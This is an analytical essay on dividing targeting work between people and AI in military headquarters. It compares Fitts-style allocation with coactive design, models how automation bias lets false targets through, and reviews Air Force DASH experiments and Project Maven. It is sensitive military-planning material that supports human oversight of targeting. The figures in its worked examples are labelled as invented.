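Critics raised similar objections to the levels of automation, which designers had introduced partly to improve on the all-or-nothing list. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) found that later users of Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale had dropped much of it. The original showed the person's actions beside the computer's, with arrows between them, and its title limited it to a single step in a decision. The familiar ten-line version describes only the computer, and researchers have applied it to whole teams doing complex work.

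Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels run from less machine power to more. Software that offers an officer three weapons to choose from ranks low on the scale. But if it has already discarded the other options and the officer cannot find out what they were, it may influence the strike more than a higher-ranking program that suggests one weapon and displays the rest. The original scheme also has a level at which the computer tells the person its choice in plenty of time for the person to stop it, but the scheme's list of functions does not include "stop".

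The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view a year later. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels of autonomy and called them counterproductive because they directed attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. It also objected that the studies implied that machine intelligence comes in discrete steps, and that a vehicle could operate at one level for an entire mission. In a set of slides, the board told the Pentagon to "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy".

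The board's replacement framework examines a system by level of command, mission phase and design trade-offs. But it begins with an "explicit allocation of cognitive functions" between human and computer. The board thus rejected the scale but kept the practice of allocating functions, provided the allocation can vary with the phase and level of command. This position is more moderate than Dekker and Woods's, and probably more usable. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, similarly wants a "joint cognitive ecosystem" while still allocating work dynamically according to the strengths of people and machines.

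The board also predicts in its slides that as machines and roles become more autonomous, the critical problems will shift to coordination between them. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of National Academies advice on military AI, likewise notes that the need for coordination grows with the technology's capabilities. If that is right, better AI will make the critics' question more pressing, though many buyers presumably expect better AI to make the question go away.

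### Pooled, sequential and reciprocal interdependence

The sociologist James Thompson made the idea of interdependence more precise in *Organizations in Action* (1967) by dividing it into three categories, which Pfaff applies to targeting.

In pooled interdependence, the parties contribute separately and someone combines the results. Pfaff's example is an estimate that fuses signals intelligence, geospatial intelligence and reports from human sources. The contributors hardly need to talk, and sometimes it is better if they don't. Three sources that all point to a launcher are convincing because each could have been wrong independently of the others. If the officers who handle the human sources have already seen the software's label on the image, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

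In sequential interdependence, one party's output is the next party's input. The Army's cycle works this way, since delivery depends on what the staff decided and detected. An error in one step can therefore affect the steps that follow. If the detecting unit passes on a location without saying how old it is, the firing unit can do everything right and still hit a place the target has left.

In reciprocal interdependence, work passes back and forth between the parties. Artillery needs munitions from logisticians to keep striking, and the effects of the strikes change what the logisticians have to deliver next. Pfaff's study opens with a similar scenario in which software is one of the parties. A program flags a group of armored vehicles whose spacing suits neither defense nor attack. Soldiers suspect that the vehicles are a feint or are protecting something valuable, such as air defenses,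 and adjust the program to look for signals and supply movements that would fit either explanation. As evidence comes in, the program revises its analysis, which gives the soldiers something new to test. It would be hard to score either party alone, because the quality of the search depends on the soldiers' guesses, which depend on what the search finds.

Thompson thought that pooled work needs common standards, sequential work needs plans, and reciprocal work needs continual mutual adjustment. This suggests that the critics are more right about some parts of targeting than others. Giving each task to the better performer should work tolerably well for pooled work, and for sequential work if someone specifies the handovers carefully. It should work worst for reciprocal work. Dynamic targeting probably involves more reciprocal work than deliberate targeting, because the staff set priorities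 and choose weapons while they are still following the target.

### Pfaff's map and the measures of fit

Pfaff uses these ideas to map the Army's targeting cycle as distributed cognition, meaning thinking shared between people and their tools. The map starts with the four functions and the main staff roles. It then adds the engineer Mica Endsley's three levels of awareness: perceiving objects, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. Arrows show which activity feeds which, and loops show where later work alters earlier work. Such a map should help a staff find where uncertainty, bias or overload is most likely to cause trouble. The published map is simplified, and Pfaff considers a complete one well beyond the scope of the study.

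Shared documents are also part of the system. The target selection standards, for instance, carry what the commander considers a good sighting to analysts who may never meet the commander, much as the chart carried the sailors' bearings to the plotter. If software applies the standards, the analysts don't have to read them and may not notice when they no longer fit how the enemy behaves.

AI software does much of the sorting of reports that staff sections would otherwise collect and correlate largely by hand, and it may propose explanations. The staff then spend less time assembling the picture and more time testing what it means. Pfaff expects this to free people for interpretation and judgment, but warns that they may lose insight into how the system reached its conclusions. Staff who assembled the picture themselves would have learned by doing so which parts of it were weak.

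To judge whether such a system deserves trust, Pfaff proposes measuring how well the whole arrangement fits its environment, rather than relying on past accuracy alone. Past accuracy is a reasonable guide for software that labels vehicles, because a person can check the label against the image. It helps much less with software that predicts the enemy's intentions or drafts a course of action, a plan such as which aircraft strike which target. Nobody can check a plan in advance, and a plan that fails may still have been the best one available. The examples in the last column apply Pfaff's measures to the launcher.

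| Measure | What testers would examine | In the launcher example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational fit | Accuracy, level of detail, use of power and bandwidth, ability to take in new data, detection of anomalies, display of uncertainty, intelligibility | Whether the display reveals that the label "launcher" rests on one blurred image |
| Inference fit | Plausibility, consistency with other knowledge, attention to current conditions, value as a guide to action | Whether "hiding beside the village" explains the evidence better than "broken down" |
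| Output and adaptability fit | Quality of the resulting decisions, response to feedback | Whether a strike on a decoy leads the staff to change what they accept as a sighting |

Some of these have a standard formula. For anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases found). It equals twice their product divided by their sum. The score depends on what the tester counts as part of the system. In an invented example, ten launchers are in the area and the software raises 16 alerts, eight of them correct. Its precision is 0.5, its recall 0.8 and its F1 score 0.62. Analysts then check the alerts and discard six of the eight false ones, but also two of the correct ones. The software and analysts together have a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 score of 0.67.

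On this measure the checking improved the result slightly, although it removed two launchers that the software had correctly identified. A test of the software alone would not have shown either effect. The formula gives precision and recall equal weight, which a commander may not want if a false alert could lead to an attack on a family's truck.

The other measures rely more on opinion. To score plausibility, staff would list competing explanations, weight the relevant factors and rate how far each explanation accounts for the evidence, ignores it or contradicts it. Pfaff treats output that enabled good decisions as clear evidence of a good fit, but concedes that nobody can fully assess a decision until it has been carried out. Even then the outcome can mislead because, as Pfaff also accepts, a successful plan may rest on spurious correlations.

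That is one reason why the study emphasizes feedback over time. It retells a story about hunters of the ancient Natufian culture, who learned that a gazelle herd needs only a few males and so killed the largest males. The method worked until the animals became too small to feed the hunters. A headquarters whose analysts slowly lose their skills could likewise get good results every month until the software fails.

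### Coactive design, step by step

Pfaff's measures suit systems that already exist. Johnson and colleagues offer a method for designing new ones, called coactive design, which organizes the work around interdependence.

To make an interdependence table, the designer first breaks the activity into parts and lists what the person and the computer each do, much as Fitts would. The designer then adds what each needs from the other. Johnson and colleagues give an example in which the computer selects an action and starts it once a person approves. Their table looks roughly like this:

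| The person | Needs from the computer | The computer | Needs from the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for options | Its status and availability | Finds options | A request, the state of the surroundings and of the supervisor |
| Asks for a selection | A ranked list and the factors that affect the choice | Selects an action | A request and preferences |
| Approves the action | A proposed action, the reasoning and the level of confidence | Starts the action | Approval and any constraints |
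| Asks for a report | The state of the action and the surroundings, and an estimate of progress | Reports | What to report, when, to whom and how |

The third row includes information that a ten-level scale leaves out. The scale says only that the computer "carries out its suggestion if the person approves." In the table, the person also needs the computer's reasons and level of confidence in order to approve, and the computer needs to be given the limits within which it may act. For example, an officer might approve a strike on the launcher only while the road is empty, and the software would need a way to receive that condition.

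The next step is to separate hard dependencies from soft ones. A hard dependency can stop the work, as when the computer can't start without approval. A soft one is optional but useful, such as a progress report, a warning or a remark that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues believe that support for soft dependencies distinguishes great teams from good ones. They base this on their own observations and say that researchers have neglected the subject. In targeting, a soft dependency may matter as much as a hard one, because an order to fire can go through without anyone mentioning that the identification rests on a single image.

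The designer then turns the dependencies into requirements for equipment and procedures. The 2011 article lists transparency, predictability and directability among the challenges of making automation a good team member, and the group's later work calls the first of these "observability". Observability means that each party can see what it needs to know about the other's state and knowledge. In the example, the officer can see how old the image is, and the software receives the report that a patrol has entered the village. Predictability means that each can rely on the other's behavior when planning its own. The officer knows, for instance, what the software will do if the launcher drives under a bridge. Directability means that each can influence what the other does. The officer can redirect the search or stop the strike, and the software can alert the officer to a change.

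Whenever the division of work changes, the designer has to go through the table again. If the software now selects the weapon, the officer no longer needs a list of weapons but does need to know why the software chose the one it did.

The National Academies committee named overlapping conditions. It judged that people and AI together will outperform either alone only if people can understand and predict the system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its output and control it in time. This is expert judgment, and it does not establish how often military systems meet these conditions.

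The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to any talk of people and software as a team, because users may expect software to act like a colleague. The committee kept the word but denied that it implies equal authority or responsibility. It also excluded a soldier's map or rifle from the team, since neither has interdependent capabilities or a shared understanding with the soldier. The map would still be part of the soldier's joint cognitive system. Critics of the team metaphor can therefore accept most of coactive design, which requires only that the parties depend on each other.

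### Objections to the joint view

De Winter and Dodou agree that theories of complementarity give designers a broad view of what to consider, but complain that the theories are hard to test and don't settle whether to automate a given function. They also cite Gavan Lintern, who argued that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously propose abandoning function allocation, and Thomas Sheridan, who helped devise the ten levels and pointed out that no one had yet worked out what human-machine cooperation means in useful terms.

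Coactive design is a good answer to Lintern and Sheridan. It starts from the division of tasks and produces things an engineer can build, such as a confidence display or a way to attach conditions to an approval. But the number of possible dependencies grows quickly with the size of the team. Pfaff's simplified map has seven staff roles, so adding one piece of software makes eight parties. Each can depend on the other seven, which gives 56 dependencies to consider for every task. A design team would have to choose which of these to examine, and could easily leave out the one that later causes an accident.

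It only partly answers the complaint about testing. The general theory is still hard to test, because when a headquarters loses control of a situation, a theorist can always find poor coordination somewhere and redraw the system's boundary to include it. The psychologists of 1951 had noticed a related problem, that researchers usually can't measure ultimate goals such as safety directly and have to settle for intermediate measures of parts of the system. The claims in an interdependence table are narrower and could turn out to be false. If officers need to see the level of confidence to approve recommendations well, then hiding it should lead them to approve more bad ones. If hiding it makes no difference, that entry in the table was wrong. But the National Academies committee found only descriptive models of human-AI teams, and none that could predict how much a change in a team's makeup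 or interface would improve its results.

Coactive design gives less help in deciding what to automate. The table can rule out a division of work. For example, if an officer has 20 seconds to approve a strike and the software can't present its reasons in a form anyone could absorb in that time, the officer can't properly approve it, however accurate the software is. But several divisions may remain, and to choose among them the designer still has to find out how well the person and the machine each perform the task, which is the question Fitts asked.

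## One strike divided by both methods

Suppose two planners each have to divide up the work of a strike on the suspected launcher near the village. Their headquarters has drone images of the whole district, which show 1,000 vehicle-sized objects, ten of them launchers. It has an analyst, an operations officer, a lawyer and a commander, along with image software and planning software. All the performance figures for this headquarters are invented for illustration.

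### The Fitts division

The first planner lists the tasks, scores people and machines on each one, and assigns it to the better scorer.

| Task | People (invented) | Machine (invented) | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the standards for a sighting | 1 draft in 10 needs revision | 4 drafts in 10 need revision | Staff |
| Find | 85% of launchers, in 17 hours | 95% of launchers, in 10 minutes | Machine |
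| Fix the position | Off by 40 meters | Off by 5 meters | Machine |
| Identify | Rejects 90% of false flags | A second program rejects 70% | Analyst |
| Track | Loses 3 vehicles in 10 | Loses 1 vehicle in 10 | Machine |
| Choose a weapon | A workable plan in 15 minutes | A workable plan in 10 seconds | Machine |
| Calculate the blast radius | Wrong 1 time in 50 | Wrong 1 time in 1,000 | Machine |
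| Judge who is nearby | Overlooks civilians 1 time in 20 | Overlooks civilians 1 time in 4 | Analyst |
| Review the law and approve | No agreed score | No agreed score | Lawyer advises, commander decides |
| Notice a late change during the attack | 8 times in 10 | 5 times in 10 | Crew |
| Assess the damage | Right 80% of the time | Right 90% of the time | Machine |

The planner can use the scores to assign every row except legal review and approval, which have to be assigned by law and policy. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff propose a similar division for the US Army in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*. AI would find and track targets, pick the best shooter and check the risk to civilians and friendly troops, but only people would give the final authorization.

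The table also helps with staffing. The software will flag about 29 of the 1,000 objects. If the analyst needs ten minutes to check each one, the work will take almost five hours, and the launcher may have moved by then. Lowrance and colleagues expect the same bottleneck on a much larger scale, with satellites and AI producing thousands of possible targets in seconds.

Their remedy is a controller that sets the amount of human checking for each target, based on the software's confidence and a risk tolerance that the commander sets on a dial. A person verifies every stage when both are low, and software runs every stage up to the final authorization when both are high. They leave experiments with this design to later work. Its weak point is probably the confidence score, since a good decoy looks like the launchers in the training data. The software may be very confident about such a decoy,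 which would then get the least checking.

### The interdependence division

The second planner uses coactive design, which organizes the work around what each party needs from the others. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) describe it more fully in *Coactive Design* than in their 2011 article. The planner starts from the same list of tasks and rates how well each party could perform each one: reliably, less than reliably, only in part, or not at all. The planner then rates what every other party could add as a supporter. Support may be required or may only improve reliability or efficiency. Designers should repeat this with different performers, but the table below shows only one arrangement.

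| Task | Who can do it | Who can support it, and what that adds |
|---|---|---|
| Set the standards | Staff | Software: efficiency, by counting how many past sightings would have qualified |
| Find | Software, less than reliably | Analyst: reliability, by searching some images the software did not flag |
| Fix the position | Software | Operator of another sensor: reliability |
| Identify | Analyst, less than reliably | Software and earlier analysts of the site: reliability |
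| Track | Software, less than reliably | Analyst: reliability, by recognizing the vehicle when it leaves cover |
| Choose a weapon | Software, in part | Operations officer: required, to say which aircraft other units need |
| Estimate civilian harm | Software and analyst, each in part | Each requires the other's half |
| Review and approve | Lawyer and commander | Analyst: required, to explain the evidence |
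| Engage | Crew | Analyst: reliability, by reporting late changes |
| Assess | Software, less than reliably | Analyst: reliability, by telling a launcher from a burning decoy |

For each kind of support the planner wants to keep, someone has to see something, predict something and be able to redirect something. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with an older project in which a robot was unsure whether it could drive over an obstacle. A person could help only by seeing the obstacle, so the robot sent a picture. The answer had to change what the robot did, and the person had to be able to count on the robot to ask. The same reasoning gives these requirements for the strike:

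| Task | See | Predict | Redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the standards | What the software counts as a sighting | How many flags a standard will produce | Change the standard during the operation |
| Find | Which areas cloud or trees hid | Which vehicles the software tends to miss | Send it back over an area |
| Fix the position | The age and likely error of the position | How soon it will be out of date | Order another look |
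| Identify | The whole image, its date, and who else has annotated the site | That an unanswered flag stays on hold | Reject the flag, or send a doubt to whoever keeps the target record |
| Track | When the software has lost the vehicle and is guessing | What it does if the vehicle goes under a bridge | Point out the right vehicle |
| Choose a weapon | Which options the software discarded | What it does if an aircraft drops out | Rule out a weapon |
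| Estimate civilian harm | The assumed blast radius and time of day | That a change of weapon reopens the estimate | Order a new calculation |
| Review and approve | Open doubts, and which confirmations were independent | Which changes cancel the approval | Attach conditions or return the case |
| Engage | The conditions on the approval | The last moment to abort | Call for an abort |
| Assess | Images from before and after | When the next image arrives | Reopen the identification |

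The "identify" row differs most from the Fitts table, which lists only "Analyst". An analyst can't make good use of a sharp picture without knowing that it is seven years old. Earlier analysts' notes must reach the person doing the review, and any doubts must reach someone who can change the record. An analyst's 2019 note about a site in Minab, Iran, that had become a school was in a tool with no link to the target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The US military has since changed the Maven Smart System to flag inconsistent intelligence and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases by itself, so a person has to bring the inconsistencies it flags to someone who can.

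Requiring an unanswered flag to stay on hold also has to be a deliberate decision. If nobody answered in time, the robot in the older project decided for itself. That may be acceptable when the question is about a rock, but not when it is about a possible target.

Every remedy can create more work. If analysts can send doubts back, someone has to read them, and the commander has to know whether an unresolved doubt stops the strike. Johnson and colleagues learned the value of rechecking the table after such a change in a robotics competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Their simulated robot had to pick up a hose, and they automated the grasp by replaying a recorded sequence of movements. The robot couldn't detect whether it was holding the hose, and the operator could no longer check. After many failures, they played the sequence one step at a time and let the operator see,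 change, repeat or skip the next movement.

In the competition, half of the 50 recorded sequences in the hose task ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered from all of them. The team finished first of 26, but the teams differed in many other ways, so the ranking can't show how much of the success came from the method.

### How many false targets get through

On average, the software correctly flags 9.5 of the ten launchers (95 percent) and wrongly flags 19.8 of the other 990 objects (2 percent). Launchers are so rare that about two flags in three are wrong, even though the software rarely errs on any one object.

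A reviewer who judges independently and rejects 90 percent of the false flags leaves about two (1.98). If seeing the software's label, "launcher", cuts the rejection rate to 60 percent, about eight (7.92) remain. The size of this drop is an assumption, though experimenters have measured how machine advice affects reviewers.

The label may also help. If the reviewer confirms 90 percent of real launchers without it and 97 percent with it, the headquarters identifies about 0.7 more launchers on average, but also gets about six more false targets. A commander in open desert might accept that trade-off, but it would be hard to justify near a village.

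The general formula is:

**False targets = N × m × r**

N is the number of objects that are not launchers, and m is the chance that the software flags one of them. The last factor, r, is the chance that the reviewer accepts such an object *given that the software has flagged it*. A planner who tests the software and the reviewer separately learns m and k, the reviewer's error rate when working without the software, but not r. N × m × k gives the right answer only if r equals k. This is the assumption of independence, which means that the reviewer is no more likely to err where the software has erred than anywhere else.

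It can fail even if the reviewer never sees the label. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied this for specialists who search breast X-rays for cancer with the help of a computer. They worked out the equations for missed cancers and say that identical ones describe false alarms. When the two judge separately, the chance that both are wrong is:

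**Chance that both are wrong = (m × k) + covariance**

Here m and k are averages over all the objects. The covariance is positive if the objects that fool the software also tend to fool the reviewer. Suppose 90 of the 990 objects are long vehicles, such as fuel trucks, that look rather like launchers.

| Objects (invented figures) | Number | Software wrongly flags | Reviewer, without the label, wrongly accepts | Expected number that pass both |
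|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look like launchers | 90 | 20% | 30% | 5.4 |
| Others | 900 | 0.2% | 8% | 0.1 |
| All | 990 | 2% | 10% | 5.5 |

The averages in the bottom row are still 2 and 10 percent, and multiplying them predicts two false targets among 990 objects. The actual figure is 5.5, because nearly all the software's false flags are vehicles that the reviewer also finds difficult. The covariance of 0.0036 accounts for the 3.6 extra false targets. This reviewer would reject 90 percent of non-launchers in a test on randomly chosen images, but only 72 percent of the software's false flags. Hiding the label would not reduce these extra errors, though a different kind of sensor might.

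Nuclear engineers have a simpler way to describe dependence, which they devised for successive actions by plant operators. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write its five original equations as one. In the notation used here it becomes:

**r = a + (1 − a) × k**

The degree of dependence, a, can be thought of as the share of cases in which the reviewer simply repeats the software's mistake. It runs from 0, where the software's error makes no difference to the reviewer, to 1, where the reviewer's error always follows. If k is 0.10 and r rises to 0.40, a is one third. The method's standard values for low, moderate and high dependence are 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2, which would leave 2.9, 4.5 and 10.9 false targets.

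Yang and Park point out that those standard values had no empirical basis. Their own estimates, from students running a simulated reactor, ranged from 20 to 100 percent for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate depended on only one or two cases in which both actions failed, and none of the pairs involved a machine's advice. The formula can show the effect of dependence, but a headquarters would have to measure its own value of a.

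More checks don't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the commander also reviews whatever the analyst has accepted. If each independently rejects 90 percent of false targets, an average of 0.2 out of 20 remain. If each instead accepts 40 percent of the false targets that reach them, 3.2 remain. Lowrance and colleagues justify skipping some of the earlier checks partly because a person still makes the final decision. How much protection that gives depends on whether the person has information other than the results of the earlier stages.

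### Changing one input at a time

The table below changes one invented input in each row. In the last column, a stays at one third.

| Change | False targets, independent reviewer | False targets, reviewer who sees the label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 7.9 |
| Better detector: wrongly flags 1% instead of 2% | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Better reviewer: wrongly accepts 5% instead of 10% when working alone | 1.0 | 7.3 |
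| Less review time: wrongly accepts 25% instead of 10% when working alone | 5.0 | 9.9 |

The better detector halves the number of false targets in both columns, but only if the analyst's behavior stays the same. If the analyst comes to trust the improved software and rejects only 20 percent of its false flags, about eight get through, as before. The benefit also depends on which errors the improvement removes. If the new version stops flagging ordinary vehicles but still flags the fuel trucks, the total in the earlier example falls only from 5.5 to 5.4.

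Strigini and colleagues give a similar example for missed cancers, using illustrative figures. Making the software fail a tenth as often on easy X-rays lowered the overall chance of a miss only from 18.9 to 18.7 percent, because readers usually did about as well on those X-rays even when the software failed. The same improvement on difficult X-rays lowered it to 17.1 percent.

Better training for the reviewer would reduce the false targets in the last column much less than one might expect. Even a reviewer who never erred alone would let through 6.6 of them, because a third of the software's mistakes would still pass. Halving *a* instead, from one third to one sixth, would reduce the number to about five. This assumes that training doesn't change how much the reviewer depends on the software, which may be too pessimistic, since training could also make analysts more willing to disagree with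 it.

A time limit can also do harm by reducing the number of flags that get a full review. If the launcher will stay for one hour, the analyst can give each flag two minutes, as in the table, or give six flags the full ten minutes. If the other 23 wait, only about two of the 9.5 correctly flagged launchers get a review. If the 23 go forward unchecked, about 16 of them will be false targets, even with an independent reviewer. Sending the most confident flags forward would do better than choosing at random, provided that confidence separates launchers from fuel trucks.

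None of these changes finds the launcher that the software missed, because the reviewer never sees it. Lowrance and colleagues say that only analysts who spot-check images without cues from the AI can catch such errors. But the roughly 970 unflagged objects contain half a launcher on average, so checking 100 of them would find one in about one of every 20 operations. Spot checks would therefore do little to protect a particular operation, though they are a reasonable way to measure the software's performance over months.

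### Where the two designs agree

Both planners let software fix the position and calculate the blast radius, and leave approval to the commander. The second planner adds little to the calculations beyond a date and a margin of error. If *a* is close to zero, the separate test scores are a good guide, and the two methods also recommend much the same design for identification.

They differ when a is large. The Fitts planner chose the analyst over the second program because the analyst rejects 90 percent of false targets and the program rejects 70 percent. But an analyst who sees the label rejects only 60 percent, so the program would leave about six false targets and the analyst about eight. With these figures, the analyst is the better choice only while a is below 22 percent. The program's 70 percent needs the same scrutiny, since two programs trained on similar pictures may well mistake the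 same fuel trucks for launchers.

A defender of Fitts can rightly reply that the planner should have tested the analyst with the label on the screen, and could then have used the rule to pick the better of the two. But a planner can use the rule only to choose among arrangements that someone has tested. The second planner asks what the analyst needs in order to disagree, and so has a reason to try another arrangement, in which the analyst records a judgment before the software shows its label. Strigini and colleagues describe the same order of work for X-rays. They think it protects the reader from bias, but doubt that readers will keep to it unless something in the setup makes them.

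In the headquarters, hiding the label would not be enough, because the analyst would know that the software had flagged every image in the queue. The planner could mix in an equal number of unflagged images, which would also serve as the spot check, but this would double the work to nearly ten hours. If the launcher is likely to move within six hours, the analyst can check the 29 flagged images but not all 58, and the planner has to decide how much of the analyst's independence from the software to give up.

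## Tests that pit people against machines on targeting tasks

Both planners worked from invented scores. To follow the Fitts rule, a real planner needs scores measured in trials where people and machines do the same targeting task. The main public source is a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), which the US Air Force held in Las Vegas in 2025.

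In each Air Force DASH sprint, software teams had about two weeks to write a tool for one kind of decision. They worked beside air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force then compared the managers' unaided work with work the tools produced or helped them produce. It took the decisions from its own model of command, which consists of 52 separate decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025).

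The DASH-1 experiment, in April 2025, dealt with an early decision in a strike, which MilitarySpot describes as determining which actions against an object are possible, permissible and desirable. For the launcher, the answer might be to bomb it, jam its radio or leave it alone. US and Canadian personnel worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. With AI, they handled twice as many problems, found three times as many valid solutions and decided seven times faster, according to Air Force figures in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the project, said machine errors were "on par with human error".

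Everyone worked without the AI first, which gave them practice before they used it. Half the staff should have started with the AI tools. Practice is unlikely to explain all of the sevenfold gain, but it may explain some of it. Practice could also have hidden mistakes that the tools introduced.

### DASH-2: two accounts of accuracy

In July 2025, six industry teams and one military team wrote tools to choose a weapon for a target that someone had already identified. This step is the "choose a weapon" row in both planners' tables. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that a single task may need weapons on two aircraft, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link. The scenario also included Army missile defense batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber weapons, which several participants found difficult to work with.

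Major General Robert Claude gave reporters the results that September. People using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates a 400-fold difference in speed per plan. But Claude said that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future.

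The errors were subtle. *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, in The War Zone, reports Claude's example, in which the software matched a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without allowing for cloud. An officer who checked only the weapon's range and the aircraft's availability would have approved the match.

The official account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), sounds more favorable. It describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and says that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

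Both accounts can be true, because the software could propose strikes that would not work and still match people if their plans failed about as often. Neither Claude nor the department gave the people's error rate. The department compared how often each side erred, while Claude described what the software's errors were like. Two sides that err equally often can do different amounts of harm. A battle manager who forgets that a destroyer is available loses an option, whereas a missile that can't detect its target through cloud may come down on the village.

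The speed figures are harder to reconcile. Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over the project, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster. That would cut 16 minutes to one minute, not to eight seconds. Ohlund may have timed more of the work, perhaps up to when a person picks an option. Ohlund and the department also reported thirty times as many solutions, but Claude's figures of ten plans against three give only about three times as many.

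Two of the firms each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read the options for one target. The tools rank their options, so in practice the officer would read only the top few. Suppose that officers read the top three and that each is valid 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. At least one would be valid in about 97 cases out of 100, but all three would be valid in only about 34, so officers would usually still have to work out which options were valid.

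It is also unclear how far DASH-2 pitted people against machines. The department says the final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using the tools, but most of the figures it published are for the software.

### DASH-3: 97 percent against 48

The September 2025 sprint was closer to a direct contest between people and machines. Seven teams again supplied tools, and the human participants came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The task was to build a full course of action, which includes routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft as well as the choice of weapon. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, some problems were standard, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged, while others were more obscure, such as protecting a disabled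 Navy ship adrift or investigating a strange electromagnetic signal.

In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, Henley reports that 97 percent of the best AI tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of people's plans. AI systems could produce plans in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes.

This is a large gap, and Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the test conditions had widened it. The Air Force had deliberately taken the participants outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. To keep the event unclassified, the Air Force replaced real networks and weapons data with approximations, so even experienced staff had to use unfamiliar numbers.

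People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The people often forgot or misremembered parts of it, while "the computer does not forget," Ohlund said. But the company behind the 97 percent had first standardized all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Its result therefore reflected the programmers' work as well as the software's. In a headquarters, somebody would have to repeat that preparation whenever the data changed. A fairer trial would have given the battle managers the prepared version too.

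The Air Force itself judged which plans were viable. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports the criteria, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff announced its effects, for example by declaring an airfield closed. A closed airfield is easy to take into account, so it is a much weaker test than cloud that blinds one type of sensor. Failing to allow for such cloud is the kind of error Claude described two months after DASH-2.

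Reporting only the best tool also makes the software look better than it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that seven equally good tools each produce viable plans 85 percent of the time and that the judges score 30 plans from each. The top scorer will average about 93 percent through luck alone. That much luck can't explain a lead of 49 points, but the winner would probably do somewhat worse next time, and the other six tools may have been well behind it.

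Even with these caveats, the best software in DASH-3 wrote acceptable plans faster and more reliably than the human participants, given a fresh briefing, an unfamiliar mix of weapons and an hour. The result covers only that task, and it doesn't follow that the software would beat experienced planners on the missions they train for. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that a force can execute.

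### How long an entry on the list stays true

In July, the Air Force rated software and people about equal on accuracy. By late September, it had software far ahead.

| | DASH-2, July 2025 | DASH-3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose weapons for an identified target | Build a full plan around the strike |
| People's speed | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Software's speed | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under a minute |
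| People's accuracy | No figure released | 48% viable |
| Software's accuracy | "On par" with people | 97% viable, for the best tool |

The difference between these results doesn't measure two months of progress in software, because the task and scenario changed, and the first result describes the tools in general while the second describes only the winner. The people may also have found DASH-3 harder. Whatever the cause, a planner who kept a Fitts list could have defended the entry "People plan at least as accurately as machines" in August but not in October, at least for plans involving several services.

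The 1951 list is more consistent with this result than one might expect. It has no entry for planning, but its machine strengths include storing information briefly, computation and handling many things at once, all of which a planner who has just received 20 pages of missile data needs. The result is harder to reconcile with the later description of people as handling planning while machines do the routine work, because planning includes much of what Fitts had already assigned to machines.

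An entry on a Fitts list could also move back to the human column. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that a request for more surveillance made him think of a reconnaissance aircraft, when a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He attributed this to a lack of training in other services' systems. Training can fix that, so a rerun of DASH-3 with people who had spent a year planning such missions might produce a much smaller gap between people and machines.

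A usable list would therefore have to record the date, task, conditions and particular tool behind each entry, and someone would have to keep repeating the tests. Official publication may be too slow to keep such a list current. The U.S. Air Force released the DASH-3 results on January 5, 2026, more than three months after the trial, which is longer than the time between the two sprints.

### An old score for Maven and its second life

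The best-known comparison of people and machines in targeting concerns recognition, and it shows why entries in a Fitts list need dates. Soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while the AI of Project Maven, the Pentagon program that led to the Maven Smart System, did so about 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in snow. Nordot credits these figures to a 2024 Bloomberg report. Tech Brew repeats the 60 and 84 percent figures and correctly labels them "as of 2024".

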